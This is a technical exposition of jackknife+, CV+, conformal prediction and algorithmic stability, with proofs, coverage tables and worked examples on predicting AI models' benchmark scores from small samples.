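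Nobody would use either algorithm, but both show a mismatch that exists in every use of the jackknife. The residuals are errors of predictors fitted to n − 1 points, but the evaluator places them around the prediction of one fitted to all n. Jackknife+ removes the mismatch by comparing the errors on the new point and on point i under f₋ᵢ, which was fitted to neither. In the even-and-odd case, every f₋ᵢ predicts 0 for the new point and has zero error on point i, so the jackknife+ interval is the single point 0, which is correct. In the other case, the interval runs from 0 to 18 and just includes the true value.

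*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) states that the plain jackknife has a finite-sample guarantee only for points already in the data, and that its coverage of new points is much more fragile. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier results, that the jackknife has a coverage guarantee close to 1 − α for new points if the algorithm is stable.

### The proof for jackknife+

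To prove that jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, Barber and colleagues treat the new point's outcome as known, which gives n + 1 complete data points. For every pair of points i and j, they fit the algorithm to the other n − 1 points and use the result to predict both. The errors form a table of leave-two-out residuals, in which Rᵢⱼ is the error on point i when both i and j are left out. Each pair is then treated as a match in a tournament. The point with the larger error loses, so i loses to j if Rᵢⱼ is larger than Rⱼᵢ, and neither loses if the errors are equal.

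The evaluator can't fill in most of this table without knowing the new outcome. But when a pair includes the new point, the fit to the remaining n − 1 points is f₋ᵢ, which the evaluator already has. The proof has three steps.

1. **If the interval misses, the new point has lost at least r comparisons.** Suppose the new outcome is above the upper end of the interval. It is then greater than f₋ᵢ(X) + Rᵢ for at least r of the old points. For each of these, the new point's error under f₋ᵢ is greater than Rᵢ, so the new point loses. The same argument works below the lower end.
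2. **Only a limited number of points can lose that often.** Let s be the number of points that lose at least r of their n comparisons. Each of them avoids losing at most n − r times. These points form s(s − 1)/2 pairs among themselves, and in every pair at least one point avoids losing. So s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s(n − r), which gives s ≤ 2(n − r) + 1. Since r is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), s is at most 2α(n + 1) − 1.
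3. **The new point is no more likely than any other to be one of them.** The data are exchangeable and the algorithm ignores their order, so each of the n + 1 points has the same probability of losing at least r times. That probability is the average of s divided by n + 1, which is less than 2α.

In the example, suppose the eleventh model scores 79 on suite B. The prediction for it without model 9 was 69.2, so its error is 9.8. This is larger than model 9's error of 8.0, so the eleventh model loses that comparison. It also loses the other nine, and 79 is outside the interval. If it scored 76 instead, its error without model 9 would be 6.8. It would not lose to model 9, and 76 would be inside the interval.

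The first two steps hold for any data. Only the third requires exchangeability, which lets us turn a count over all n + 1 points into a probability for the new one. In the example, the eleventh model must be like a random pick from the eleven. The third step also requires an algorithm that treats the data points symmetrically, so it can't give more weight to recent models. Random choices during fitting are allowed if they don't favour any data point. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but then the residuals are large and the interval is wide.

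### Small samples and the exact count

The usual statement of the theorem, 1 − 2α, rounds off the count in the second step. At small sample sizes the unrounded count is noticeably better. For a target of 90%, it gives the following worst-case coverage:

| Data points (n) | Rank r | Most points that can lose r times | Guaranteed coverage of jackknife+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 of 11 | 90.9% |
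| 20 | 19 | 3 of 21 | 85.7% |
| 50 | 46 | 9 of 51 | 82.4% |
| 200 | 181 | 39 of 201 | 80.6% |

With ten models, a data point counts only if it loses all ten of its comparisons, and at most one can do that. The factor of two therefore makes no difference in the worked example, where the jackknife-minmax interval is 1.4 points wider than the jackknife+ interval and has no better guarantee.

The interval is infinitely wide when the rank r is larger than n, which sets a minimum sample size. A finite interval needs (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or equivalently α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

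| Target | Points for a finite interval | Points for a worst-case guarantee from 1 − 2α |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

The last column applies to an evaluator who wants the full target in the worst case and relies on the theorem as stated. To guarantee 95% coverage, this evaluator must set α to 0.025, which requires 39 points. The exact count gives the same guarantee with 19 points. At that size, a 95% jackknife+ interval already uses the most extreme values, so it misses only if the new point loses all 19 comparisons, which at most one of the 20 points can do.

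These minimums are easy to meet with 200 items but not when each data point is a whole score. In the running example, the 20 sources are just enough for a finite 95% interval, whose ends depend on the single most extreme value on each side. None of these methods can give a finite 95% interval with ten models.

Splitting the data makes the shortage worse. In split conformal prediction, the evaluator fits the predictor on one part of the data and computes residuals only on the rest. This requires only one fit and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α, without the factor of two. But the minimums in the middle column then apply to the second part alone. With ten models and a 90% target, the evaluator would need nine for residuals, leaving only one to estimate the gap between the suites. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*,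 advise against splitting for this reason. They work with fast approximations to computationally demanding simulations, where each data point requires a full run and training sets are small.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Full conformal prediction uses all the data and still has coverage of at least 1 − α. For each candidate value of the new outcome, the evaluator adds the new point with that value to the data, fits one predictor to all n + 1 points, and keeps the candidate if the new point's residual is no larger than the r-th smallest of the other residuals. All the residuals come from the same fit, so they can be ranked together, and at most a share α of the points can rank in the top α.

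Jackknife+ uses a different fit for each pair of points, so the results need not form a ranking. Point 1 can lose to point 2, point 2 to point 3, and point 3 to point 1. Such circles let more points have many losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with ten points and α = 0.4, where a point counts as hard to predict if it loses at least six of its nine comparisons. In a ranking, at most four points can be hard to predict. But if seven points are arranged in a circle, and each loses to the next three around the circle and to all three points outside it, then all seven have six losses.

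This tournament can arise from real data and a real algorithm. Suppose the data are a fixed pool of ten distinct points, all with outcome 0, in random order, and the last one is the new point. Any eight of the points determine which two are missing, so an algorithm trained on those eight can predict −2 for the missing point that should lose and −1 for the other, or −1 for both if neither should lose. The jackknife+ interval then misses whenever the new point is one of the seven, so a nominal 60% interval covers only 30% of the time. With 200 data points and a 90% target, the same construction puts 39 points in the circle, and coverage is 80.6%. The exact count therefore can't be improved for data that are merely exchangeable.

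For independent draws from one distribution, the known result is weaker at realistic sizes. Barber and colleagues construct a case in which the coverage of jackknife+ is at most

1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n)

In their construction, slightly less than a 2α share of the points is hard to predict, and the algorithm predicts the rest perfectly. Its error on a hard point depends on which other point is also left out, and these errors are set so that nearly every hard point has a larger error than all the easy points and about half of the other hard ones. With α = 0.1, such a point has the larger error in about 80% + 10% = 90% of its comparisons, which is enough for the interval to miss it.

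The correction term makes this theorem uninformative for test suites. At 300 points the term equals 0.83, so for a 90% target the theorem's upper limit on coverage is 163%. The limit falls below 100% only at about 8,100 points, and below the 90% target at about 38,000. Barber and colleagues say that the constant 6 is an artefact of their proof and could be smaller. Until someone reduces it, the theorem shows that the factor of two is unavoidable only for very large independent samples. For small samples, the argument that it is unavoidable relies on the shuffled pool.

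For some algorithms, including the rule in the worked example, the factor never applies. That rule predicts from an average gap. For any two of the eleven models, the average gap of all eleven lies between the average of the other nine and the midpoint of the pair's gaps, so both averages are on the same side of that midpoint. The model whose gap is further from one average is therefore also further from the other. This means the comparisons follow a single ranking, by distance from the average of all eleven, and jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1 − α at every sample size. In the example, full conformal prediction gives exactly the same interval, 61.2 to 77.2.

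An evaluator who needs the full 1 − α coverage has little reason to avoid full conformal prediction when the rule is simple and there are only ten or twenty models. The usual objection is that the method in principle needs a new fit for every possible outcome, and Barber and colleagues consider it impractical in many applied settings. But with so few models and a simple rule, trying every score from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 takes about a thousand trivial fits.

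### Guarantees for jackknife-minmax and CV+

Jackknife-minmax recovers coverage of 1 − α by making it harder for a point to lose. Point i loses to j only if its smallest error, over all choices of a second missing point, is larger than Rⱼᵢ. Among the points that lose at least r times under this rule, the one with the smallest minimum error can't lose to any of the others, since their errors are all at least as large. Its r or more losses are therefore to points outside the group, so the group has at most α(n + 1) points. The rest of the proof is the same as for jackknife+. The interval is usually wider than it needs to be, because its ends depend on the most extreme leave-one-out predictions.

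CV+ has a slightly weaker guarantee than jackknife+. No fit leaves out only one of two points in the same fold, so the tournament has no comparisons within folds, and the count in the second step becomes looser. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − 2α minus the smaller of two terms:

2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1) and (1 − K/n)/(K + 1)

The first term comes from a different argument, which treats each fold as a separate split conformal test and averages the K results. It is small when there are few large folds. The second comes from the tournament and is small when there are many small folds. In between, neither helps much. With 200 data points, the loss beyond 2α is:

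| Folds | 5 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further loss of guaranteed coverage (percentage points) | 3.9 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 0 |

Ten folds, a common default, gives the weakest guarantee of any number of equal folds at this sample size. A nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 71.4% coverage, or 72.3% with a slightly sharper version of the first term from Angelopoulos and colleagues. They also point out that the tournament bound for CV+ requires the n + 1 points to be part of a longer exchangeable sequence, with enough new points to fill a fold. This is slightly stronger than requiring the n + 1 points to be exchangeable. Independent draws meet the condition, but it can fail if the n + 1 points are the whole pool.

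These are worst cases, and the method that preceded CV+ worked well in practice before anyone had proved a guarantee for it. Vladimir Vovk introduced it in *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012). The paper had no theoretical results on validity and relied on experiments with a data set of spam emails. The method's prediction set always lies inside the CV+ interval and is often identical to it. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) explains that a finite-sample guarantee of 1 − α coverage is hard to prove because results from different folds are dependent, although coverage is often accurate in practice.

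### The guarantee is an average over data sets

All of these probabilities are over both the old data and the new point, but an evaluator has only one set of old data and may use it to predict many new scores. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, point out that an average coverage of 90% is compatible with intervals that always contain the new score for nine data sets in ten and never contain it for the tenth.

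Bian and Barber prove that jackknife+ can't rule this out. Whenever the features vary continuously, some algorithm gives jackknife+ almost no coverage on at least a fraction α − 6√(log n / n) of data sets. The correction term is the same as before, so for a 90% target this bound is also uninformative below about 38,000 data points. The algorithm in the proof is artificial, but according to *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023), Bian and Barber also observed the failure in ordinary linear regression when the number of data points was close to the number of features.

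CV+ has a guarantee for individual data sets if its folds are large. With K folds of m points each, its miss rate is at most 2α + √(2 log(K/δ)/m) for all but a share δ of data sets. For 200 points in ten folds, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 88%, which is nearly useless. Split conformal prediction does better. With 100 of the 200 points reserved for residuals, its miss rate is at most 21% on nine data sets in ten.

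### What happened in experiments

Barber and colleagues tested the methods at sizes typical of test suites, with a target coverage of 90%. They drew 200 training points at random from each of three real data sets, which covered crime rates in 1,994 communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts and the use of medical services by 33,005 people. They fitted ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, measured coverage on the remaining points, and repeated everything 20 times.

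The jackknife and jackknife+ both had coverage very close to 90%, with intervals of similar width. Jackknife+ intervals were slightly wider and covered slightly more where the algorithm was less stable. Jackknife-minmax generally covered more than 90%, while intervals based on training errors covered less than 90% in some settings. Ten-fold CV+ intervals were typically a little wider than jackknife+ intervals, and split conformal intervals were wider still. Hatstatt and colleagues also describe the observed coverage of jackknife+ as usually close to 1 − α.

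The training and test points were drawn at random, so they were exchangeable, as jackknife+ assumes. The results are therefore good evidence that jackknife+ rarely comes near its worst case when this assumption holds, but they can't show how it performs on a test suite whose items or models are not a random sample.

A simulation with least squares regression showed a clearer difference between the methods. The training set always had 100 points, and the number of features ranged from 5 to 200. With far fewer features than points, the jackknife and jackknife+ were nearly identical, and both had about 90% coverage. At 100 features, the jackknife's coverage fell to about 50%, while jackknife+ stayed at about 90% with only slightly wider intervals. The two methods agreed again when the number of features was well above 100. When many solutions fitted the data perfectly, Barber and colleagues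 chose the one with the smallest coefficients, and that solution's predictions become steadier once there are many more features than points.

The difficult case in this simulation could plausibly arise with benchmark scores. Suppose an evaluator fits a least squares formula to ten AI models, using their scores on nine other suites and a constant term. The formula then has as many coefficients as data points, so removing one model can greatly change the prediction for a new one. Jackknife+ intervals include this change and can become very wide as a result, whereas plain jackknife intervals leave it out.

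## What algorithmic stability adds, and whether it can be checked

In Barber and colleagues' regression simulation, the plain jackknife's coverage fell to about 50% when removing one data point could greatly change the fitted formula. An algorithm is stable if removing one training point rarely changes a prediction by more than a small amount. For stable algorithms, the plain jackknife has a coverage guarantee, and the jackknife+ guarantee rises from 1 − 2α to nearly 1 − α. But the proven guarantees are weak at the size of most test suites. An evaluator also can't confirm by experiment that a complicated algorithm is stable, so the guarantees are mainly useful for algorithms simple enough to analyse mathematically.

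### Stability at new points and at training points

Barber and colleagues define stability with a distance ε and a probability ν. As before, f is the predictor fitted to all n data points and f₋ᵢ is the predictor fitted without point i. An algorithm has (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability if, at a new point X,

P(|f(X) − f₋ᵢ(X)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ν

An algorithm is stable if removing one training point moves its prediction for a new point by more than ε with probability at most ν. This probability is over the draw of the data, so stability depends on the algorithm, the data distribution and the sample size. The same algorithm can be stable with 500 data points but unstable with 50. A larger ε allows a smaller ν.

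In-sample stability applies the same condition at the removed point itself, so f(Xᵢ) has to be close to f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ). This is usually much harder to satisfy. For example, an algorithm might predict by copying the outcome of the most similar training point. With 200 training points, removing one changes the prediction for a new point only if the removed point was the most similar, which has a probability of 1 in 200. But every training point is most similar to itself, so the algorithm predicts that point's own outcome when it is included and copies a different point's outcome when it is removed. This algorithm is therefore stable out of sample and usually unstable in sample.

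In-sample instability is a form of overfitting, and it explains why errors on training points are too small. Leave-one-out intervals need only out-of-sample stability. If an algorithm has in-sample stability too, the evaluator doesn't need to leave any points out. Barber and colleagues prove that an interval based on ordinary training errors, widened by 2ε at each end, then has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, has both kinds of stability. Methods that set many coefficients to exactly zero can't have in-sample stability, according to an earlier proof that Barber and colleagues cite.

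### From stability to coverage

Suppose the data points are independent draws from one distribution and the algorithm has (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability. Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife interval, widened by ε at each end, then has coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν, and that the jackknife+ interval, widened by 2ε at each end, has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν.

The two algorithms that gave the plain jackknife zero coverage show the effect of widening the interval. In both cases, removing a point changes every new prediction by exactly 1, so ε = 1 and ν = 0. Widening the interval by 1 on each side turns the single point 1 into a range from 0 to 2 in the even-and-odd case, and the range from 1 to 19 into 0 to 20 in the other. Both intervals now contain the true outcome of 0.

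The proof for the jackknife compares it with an ideal interval that nobody can compute.

1. **Build the ideal interval.** Suppose the evaluator knew the new outcome. For each old point, the evaluator could then fit the algorithm to the other n − 1 old points plus the new one, and record the error on the omitted point. The new point's own error under f comes from the same recipe, which is to fit n of the n + 1 points and predict the one left out. All n + 1 errors are therefore exchangeable, and an interval built from them with a target of 1 − α − √ν has at least that coverage.
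2. **Compare the ideal errors with the real ones.** The real leave-one-out residual for point i differs from the ideal one only because its fit lacks the new point. Neither fit includes point i, so the difference is the effect of removing one training point on a prediction for a fresh point. By stability, it exceeds ε with probability at most ν.
3. **Count the large differences.** On average, at most a share ν of the residuals differ by more than ε. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, then implies that this share reaches √ν with probability at most √ν. Whenever it stays below √ν, the widened jackknife interval contains the ideal one.

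The lower target in the first step and the exceptional cases in the third each contribute √ν to the total loss of 2√ν. For jackknife+, a similar comparison with the jackknife interval adds another 2√ν.

Because these bounds depend on the square root of ν, ν must be very small to guarantee coverage close to the target. To limit the loss to 5 points, ν can be no more than 1 in 1,600 for the jackknife and 1 in 6,400 for jackknife+. Even without stability, jackknife+ is guaranteed at least 80% coverage for a 90% target, so the stability bound improves on that guarantee only if ν is below 1 in 1,600. Stability makes no difference to the jackknife-minmax guarantee, which is already 1 − α.

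An evaluator can skip the widening if the probability density of the outcomes, given the features, never exceeds some value c. The strips that the widening adds then contain little probability, and leaving them out lowers coverage by at most 2εc for the jackknife and 4εc for jackknife+. Suppose scores are normally distributed around their expected value with a standard deviation of 8 points. The density is then at most 5% per point, so with ε = 0.5 points, skipping the widening lowers coverage by up to 5 percentage points for the jackknife and 10 for jackknife+. An evaluator can't do this for single items marked right or wrong, because those outcomes have no density.

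### A plain accuracy score is always stable

An accuracy score is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. Removing one item changes the average by the gap between that item's score and the average of the others, divided by n. The gap can't exceed 1, so the change is at most 1/n. Because this holds for every possible set of results, the average has (1/n, 0) stability under any distribution. It also has in-sample stability, since it predicts the same value for every item.

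In the running example of 200 items, a single item can move the score by at most half a percentage point, and removing a source of ten items can move it by at most 5 points. Estimates that give a few hard tasks much more influence can change by more.

A plain accuracy score is therefore stable, but its error bar can still be wrong. The average is just as stable when items share a passage, when someone picked them by hand, or when a filter removed the easy ones. With a correlation of 0.2 within sources, the ordinary 95% interval for population accuracy had coverage of roughly 76%, although removing one item could hardly move its centre. The stability theorem also assumes independent data, and it concerns the result on one new item. In the running example, the interval for that result included both possible outcomes anyway.

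Stability also adds little to jackknife+ when the prediction is a simple average, such as the average gap between two suites, because coverage is then already at least 1 − α for exchangeable data. The stability bounds are more useful for rules that predict a model's score from its results on other benchmarks, because the prediction for a new model can depend heavily on a few of the old models.

### Nearest neighbours need thousands of points

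One such rule averages the outcomes of the K most similar data points. An evaluator might predict a model's score on a suite from the five models with the most similar scores on other suites. Removing a training point leaves the prediction unchanged unless that point is one of the K neighbours, which has probability K/n. As Barber and colleagues point out, this gives ε = 0 and ν = K/n for any distribution of the data, even if the predictions are poor. The jackknife interval therefore doesn't have to be widened, and its coverage is at least 1 − α − 2√(K/n).

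With K = 5 and n = 200, ν is only 2.5%, but 2√0.025 is 0.316. The guarantee for a nominal 90% interval is therefore about 58%. The loss shrinks slowly as the sample grows:

| Data points (K = 5) | Loss in the jackknife bound | Loss in the jackknife+ stability bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.6 points | 63.2 points |
| 2,000 | 10.0 points | 20.0 points |
| 8,000 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 32,000 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |

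With a 90% coverage target, the jackknife needs 8,000 data points for its stability bound to reach 85%. At that size, the stability bound for jackknife+ has only just reached the 80% that jackknife+ guarantees without any stability assumption. With fewer than 25 data points, the jackknife bound is negative.

Much of this 32-point loss comes from the proof, so it is better read as a limit of the general theorem than as a forecast of how the method will perform. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which allows for the new point occasionally being a neighbour of very many old points. That can't happen if the evaluator measures similarity by a single feature. The new point can then be among the five nearest neighbours of at most five old points on each side, so at most ten of the 200 residuals differ from the ideal ones. The 181st smallest residual is therefore at least as large as the 171st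 smallest ideal residual, and coverage is at least 171/201, or 85%. This argument weakens as the number of features grows, because one point can then be a close neighbour of many others.

### Coverage for the data in hand

These stability bounds are also averages over repeated data sets, so they don't guarantee coverage for the one data set an evaluator has. Split conformal prediction shows how much coverage can vary between data sets. Its predictor doesn't depend on the points that supply the residuals, so with the predictor fixed, only the residual cutoff is random. With 20 residuals and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 19th smallest residual. Coverage is the share of future points whose errors fall below this cutoff.

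If the errors are independent and have no ties, this share follows a beta distribution that doesn't depend on the data or the predictor:

| Residuals | Average coverage | Standard deviation | One data set in ten has coverage below | Data sets with coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 82% | 7% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 87% | Almost none |

The basic version that Angelopoulos and colleagues present uses half the data for fitting, so 20 residuals require 40 data points. An unlucky cutoff makes the intervals too narrow for every later prediction, so making more predictions from the same data doesn't average out the error.

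For jackknife+, an unlucky data set can affect the fitted predictors as well as the cutoff. Bian and Barber's counterexample for jackknife+ also applies to full conformal prediction, so that method's stronger average guarantee doesn't protect an evaluator from an unlucky data set. Because the failures Bian and Barber observed in linear regression came from instability, they conjectured that a stability assumption would rule them out.

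Ruiting Liang and Rina Foygel Barber proved the conjecture in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*. Their condition is that predictions change little when the training set grows by m points, where m is large. The larger m is necessary because the proof adds m imaginary test points to the data and uses the share the interval misses to estimate its miss rate for this data set. One extra point would be a useless estimate of that rate. For a slightly widened jackknife+ interval, the miss rate is then below

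α + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2 × min(n, m)))

plus a term that grows with instability. This holds for all but a share 3δ of data sets, plus another such term.

The formula gives little assurance for data sets the size of typical test suites. Suppose the algorithm is perfectly stable, so that both extra terms vanish, and the evaluator wants a guarantee that holds for nine data sets in ten. With 200 data points and a 90% coverage target, the miss rate could still be as high as 38%. Lowering that limit to 15%, which is 5 points above the target miss rate, would take about 6,100 data points. Liang and Barber also give a version for full conformal prediction, which requires stable predictions at points that belong to both training sets.

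Other results describe what happens as the sample grows without limit. Steinberger and Leeb (2023) proved that, for a stable algorithm, the jackknife's coverage given the data in hand converges to the target. Their theorem allows the number of features to grow with the sample but requires outcomes with a continuous distribution, which excludes right-or-wrong results. Amann, Leeb and Steinberger (2025) removed this restriction in *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability*. They require only that the algorithm be stable and that its prediction errors not grow without limit. If the outcomes aren't continuous, the interval must also be widened slightly, and its coverage in the limit is then at least 1 − α.

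Amann and colleagues show that the jackknife and jackknife+ have equivalent coverage guarantees in large samples when the algorithm is stable. Liang and Barber also had a large-sample result for jackknife+, but it assumes a fixed distribution, so the number of features can't grow with the sample size. Amann and colleagues object that simpler methods, such as the bootstrap, typically work in that setting. Their own setting, which lets the number of features grow, is closer to predicting benchmark scores, where an evaluator may have about as many suites as models. But least squares regression was also least stable there.

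Stability is close to necessary for the plain jackknife. Amann and colleagues prove that, for algorithms whose predictions and outcomes don't have extreme tails, large-sample coverage fails if one more data point keeps shifting the average prediction. It also fails if the shift caused by each new point vanishes but the variance of the predictions never converges. They leave one case open, in which the shifts persist but average to zero.

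Jackknife+ can rely on a weaker condition, that swapping one training point for another has little effect on the prediction. An algorithm that always predicts its number of training points meets this condition, because a swap leaves the number unchanged. The plain jackknife fails for this algorithm because removing a point changes the prediction. Amann and colleagues think the difference between the two conditions is small in practice, but they still prefer jackknife+ because it keeps its 1 − 2α guarantee when stability fails.

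### Why no test can certify a black box

An evaluator could try to test whether an algorithm is stable by removing points one at a time, refitting, and measuring how far the predictions move. Kim and Barber (2022) studied the limits of such tests in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*. In a black-box test, the evaluator may run the algorithm any number of times on real, resampled or invented data and look at the predictions, but may not inspect the algorithm's code. Kim and Barber also require the test to be valid, meaning that its chance of wrongly certifying an unstable algorithm is at most some limit, such as 10%, for every algorithm and every distribution.

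The simplest test splits the available data into separate sets of n points. On each set, the evaluator fits the algorithm with and without the last point and compares the two predictions for a new point. If few enough of these pairs of predictions differ by more than ε, the evaluator certifies the algorithm as stable. Although this test makes only one comparison per set, Kim and Barber prove that, in the most relevant cases, no valid black-box test has a better chance of certifying a stable algorithm.

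Let N be the number of labelled data points available and ν* the algorithm's true probability of a change larger than ε. With a 10% limit on false certificates, the chance of certifying the algorithm is at most

0.1 × ((1 − ν*)/(1 − ν))^(N/n)

The evaluator normally wants to know whether the algorithm is stable at the full sample size, so N = n. If the algorithm is perfectly stable and the evaluator tolerates ν = 10%, the chance of certifying it is at most 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. Ignoring the data and issuing a certificate at random 10% of the time would do almost as well.

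The proof shows why more refits don't help. It compares a stable algorithm with an altered copy that behaves identically unless its training data include one particular value, in which case its predictions are wildly wrong. The value is one that the test never tries, and the data distribution is changed so that it occasionally occurs. With n = 200, a frequency of about 1 in 1,900 per data point puts the value in 10% of training sets, which makes the altered copy borderline unstable. But the evaluator's own 200 points will lack the value 90% of the time, and the two algorithms then produce identical results. A valid test can certify the altered copy at most 10% of the time, so it can't certify the original much more often.

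To certify a perfectly stable algorithm every time, the evaluator needs many data sets of the size in question:

| Tolerated ν | Best chance of a certificate with 200 points | Separate sets of 200 for a certain certificate | Labelled points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 22 | 4,400 |
| 1% | 10.1% | 230 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,600 | 10.01% | 3,683 | About 737,000 |

The last row gives the level at which the plain jackknife loses 5 points of coverage. An evaluator with that much data would not need a method designed for small samples.

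Knowing that the algorithm always produces a simple predictor helps little. Kim and Barber obtain nearly the same limit when the test has access to the formula of every fitted predictor, and even when every predictor is known to be linear or constant. This is because the fitting procedure could still map data to formulas in any way.

Their proof requires infinitely many possible values, so that some value always goes untried. Benchmark scores and right-or-wrong results have only finitely many. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) covers this case and also limits how much computation the test can use. It shows that when data are scarce, a valid test can do much better than chance only if it can search essentially all the possible values. This might be possible for a few yes-or-no features. But if the features are a model's scores on nine other suites, each reported to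 a tenth of a point between 0 and 100, there are about 10²⁷ combinations to search.

Instability is much easier to show than stability. If an algorithm has (ε, ν) stability, then on average at most a share ν of the leave-one-out predictions for a new point move by more than ε. By Markov's inequality, the share that moves this much reaches one tenth with probability at most 10ν, which is about 0.6% when ν is 1 in 1,600. So if an evaluator removes each of ten models in turn and the prediction for an eleventh moves by more than ε at least once, the evaluator has good evidence against this level of stability. If it never moves that much, the evaluator learns little about what would happen with another ten models.

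### What known structure allows

These limits apply only if the evaluator treats the algorithm as a black box. The results for averages and nearest neighbours follow from how those methods work, hold for any distribution, and require no test. Proofs also exist for ridge regression and bagging, which averages predictors fitted to many resamples of the data.

Linear methods let an evaluator calculate exactly how much removing a point would change a prediction, without refitting anything. In least squares or ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the prediction for a new point is a weighted sum of the old outcomes, plus any fixed terms. Removing point i changes that prediction by the weight on point i multiplied by that point's signed leave-one-out error. An average is the special case in which every weight is 1/n. The evaluator can therefore see which models most influence a prediction. This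 calculation applies only to the observed data, so a general guarantee would still need a bound on the weights and errors in other data sets.

An evaluator might also test stability at a smaller sample size. With 4,400 labelled points, the simple test can certify a perfectly stable algorithm at n = 200 for ν = 10%. Applying that result to a predictor fitted to all 4,400 points requires assuming that the algorithm doesn't become less stable as the data grow. This is plausible for most ordinary methods, but the test can't confirm it for a black box.

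Two proposals might make stability easier to check. Kim and Barber note that the jackknife proof needs only that adding the new point would leave the residuals in the actual data nearly unchanged, not stability over every possible data set. This weaker property may be easier to test because all the data except the new point are already known. Luo and Barber suggest studying algorithms that are only partly black boxes, such as a complicated procedure that builds features for a simple regression. An evaluator can already use this idea if the features come from a language model fixed before anyone collected the scores. Removing a data point then changes only the regression, whose structure is known. Both papers leave the general theory to future work.

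Evaluators can answer a narrower question with held-out data. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish the error of one fitted predictor from the average error of the algorithm that produced it. Suppose an evaluator fits a score predictor to 150 models and holds out another 50. The 50 held-out scores directly measure how well this predictor works on similar models. They are much weaker evidence of how well the algorithm would do if refitted to a different 150 models. Luo and Barber prove that no black-box test can reliably establish the algorithm's average error unless the available data are many times larger than the training set. Assuming stability doesn't remove this limit, except when the algorithm is so stable that it produces almost the same predictor from every data set.

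## Out-of-bag intervals from resampled ensembles

An evaluator who can't certify that an algorithm is stable can still make it more stable. The standard way is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The evaluator draws many resamples of the data, fits the same algorithm to each, and averages the predictions. The fitted predictors form an ensemble, such as a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees.

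Bagging also produces leave-one-out predictions with almost no extra computation. A resample of n points drawn with replacement omits any given data point about 37% of the time. An omitted point is out-of-bag for the predictor fitted to that resample, so it provides a fair test of that predictor.

### The jackknife+-after-bootstrap

Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, build a jackknife+ interval from these errors.

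1. Draw B resamples of m points each from the n data points.
2. Fit a predictor to each resample.
3. For each data point i, average the predictors whose resamples did not contain it. This average is the leave-one-out predictor f₋ᵢ, and its error on point i is the residual Rᵢ.
4. Use every f₋ᵢ to predict the new point, and build the interval from f₋ᵢ(X) − Rᵢ and f₋ᵢ(X) + Rᵢ exactly as in jackknife+.

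With 200 data points and an ensemble of 50 predictors, ordinary jackknife+ would refit the whole ensemble 200 times, which takes 10,000 fits, while the new method takes 50. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, with neural networks and 40 data points, the new method ran in 8.8 seconds instead of 258.

Coverage is at least 1 − 2α for any exchangeable data and any base algorithm, provided that neither the algorithm nor the averaging step depends on the order of its inputs. A median or trimmed mean can replace the average. The guarantee also requires the evaluator to choose the number of resamples at random, which is an unusual condition.

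The reason is that the tournament proof for jackknife+ has to treat the new point exactly like the old ones. Suppose the evaluator fixes B at 50. All 50 resamples lack the new point, because the evaluator never had it, but only about 18 lack any given old point, which breaks the symmetry. Kim and colleagues restore it by imagining a larger, fixed number of resamples drawn from all n + 1 points and discarding every resample that contains the new point. The remaining resamples are ordinary resamples of the old points, and their number follows a binomial distribution. The evaluator can therefore skip the imaginary step and draw B from that distribution. With 200 data points and an imaginary total of 135, B averages about 50 and typically falls between 44 and 55. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the exact count for small samples also carries over.

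In practice the random draw of B hardly matters. On 200 data points, Kim and colleagues found essentially the same coverage and width with B fixed at 50. Their main experiments used only 40 training points from each of the three data sets on which Barber and colleagues had tested jackknife+. Coverage was close to the 90% target for ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, and the intervals were generally no wider than those from refitting the full ensemble for every point. Compared with jackknife+ on a single predictor, bagging narrowed the intervals for random forests and sometimes for neural networks, but not consistently for ridge regression, which is already stable.

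In *Efficient Predictive Inference with Jackknife+ under Ensemble Learning*, Xu reports average coverage of 89.0% to 91.2% with 200 data points, across the nine combinations of data set and algorithm. Xu also tried pooling the errors of the individual predictors without first averaging their predictions. Coverage was then as high as 99.2%, and intervals were up to 56% wider, because a single predictor fitted to one resample is much noisier than the average. As in the jackknife+ experiments, the training and test points were exchangeable.

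### Too few resamples and influential data points

A bagged prediction can be unstable because the resamples are drawn at random or, separately, because it depends heavily on one data point. Suppose an algorithm predicts a score of 100 if its training data include a particular point, and 0 otherwise. About 63% of resamples contain that point, so the bagged prediction is about 63. With 50 resamples, it varies by about 7 points either way, depending on which resamples are drawn. With enough resamples, this variation becomes negligible, but if the evaluator removes that point from the data, the prediction falls to 0 however many resamples there are.

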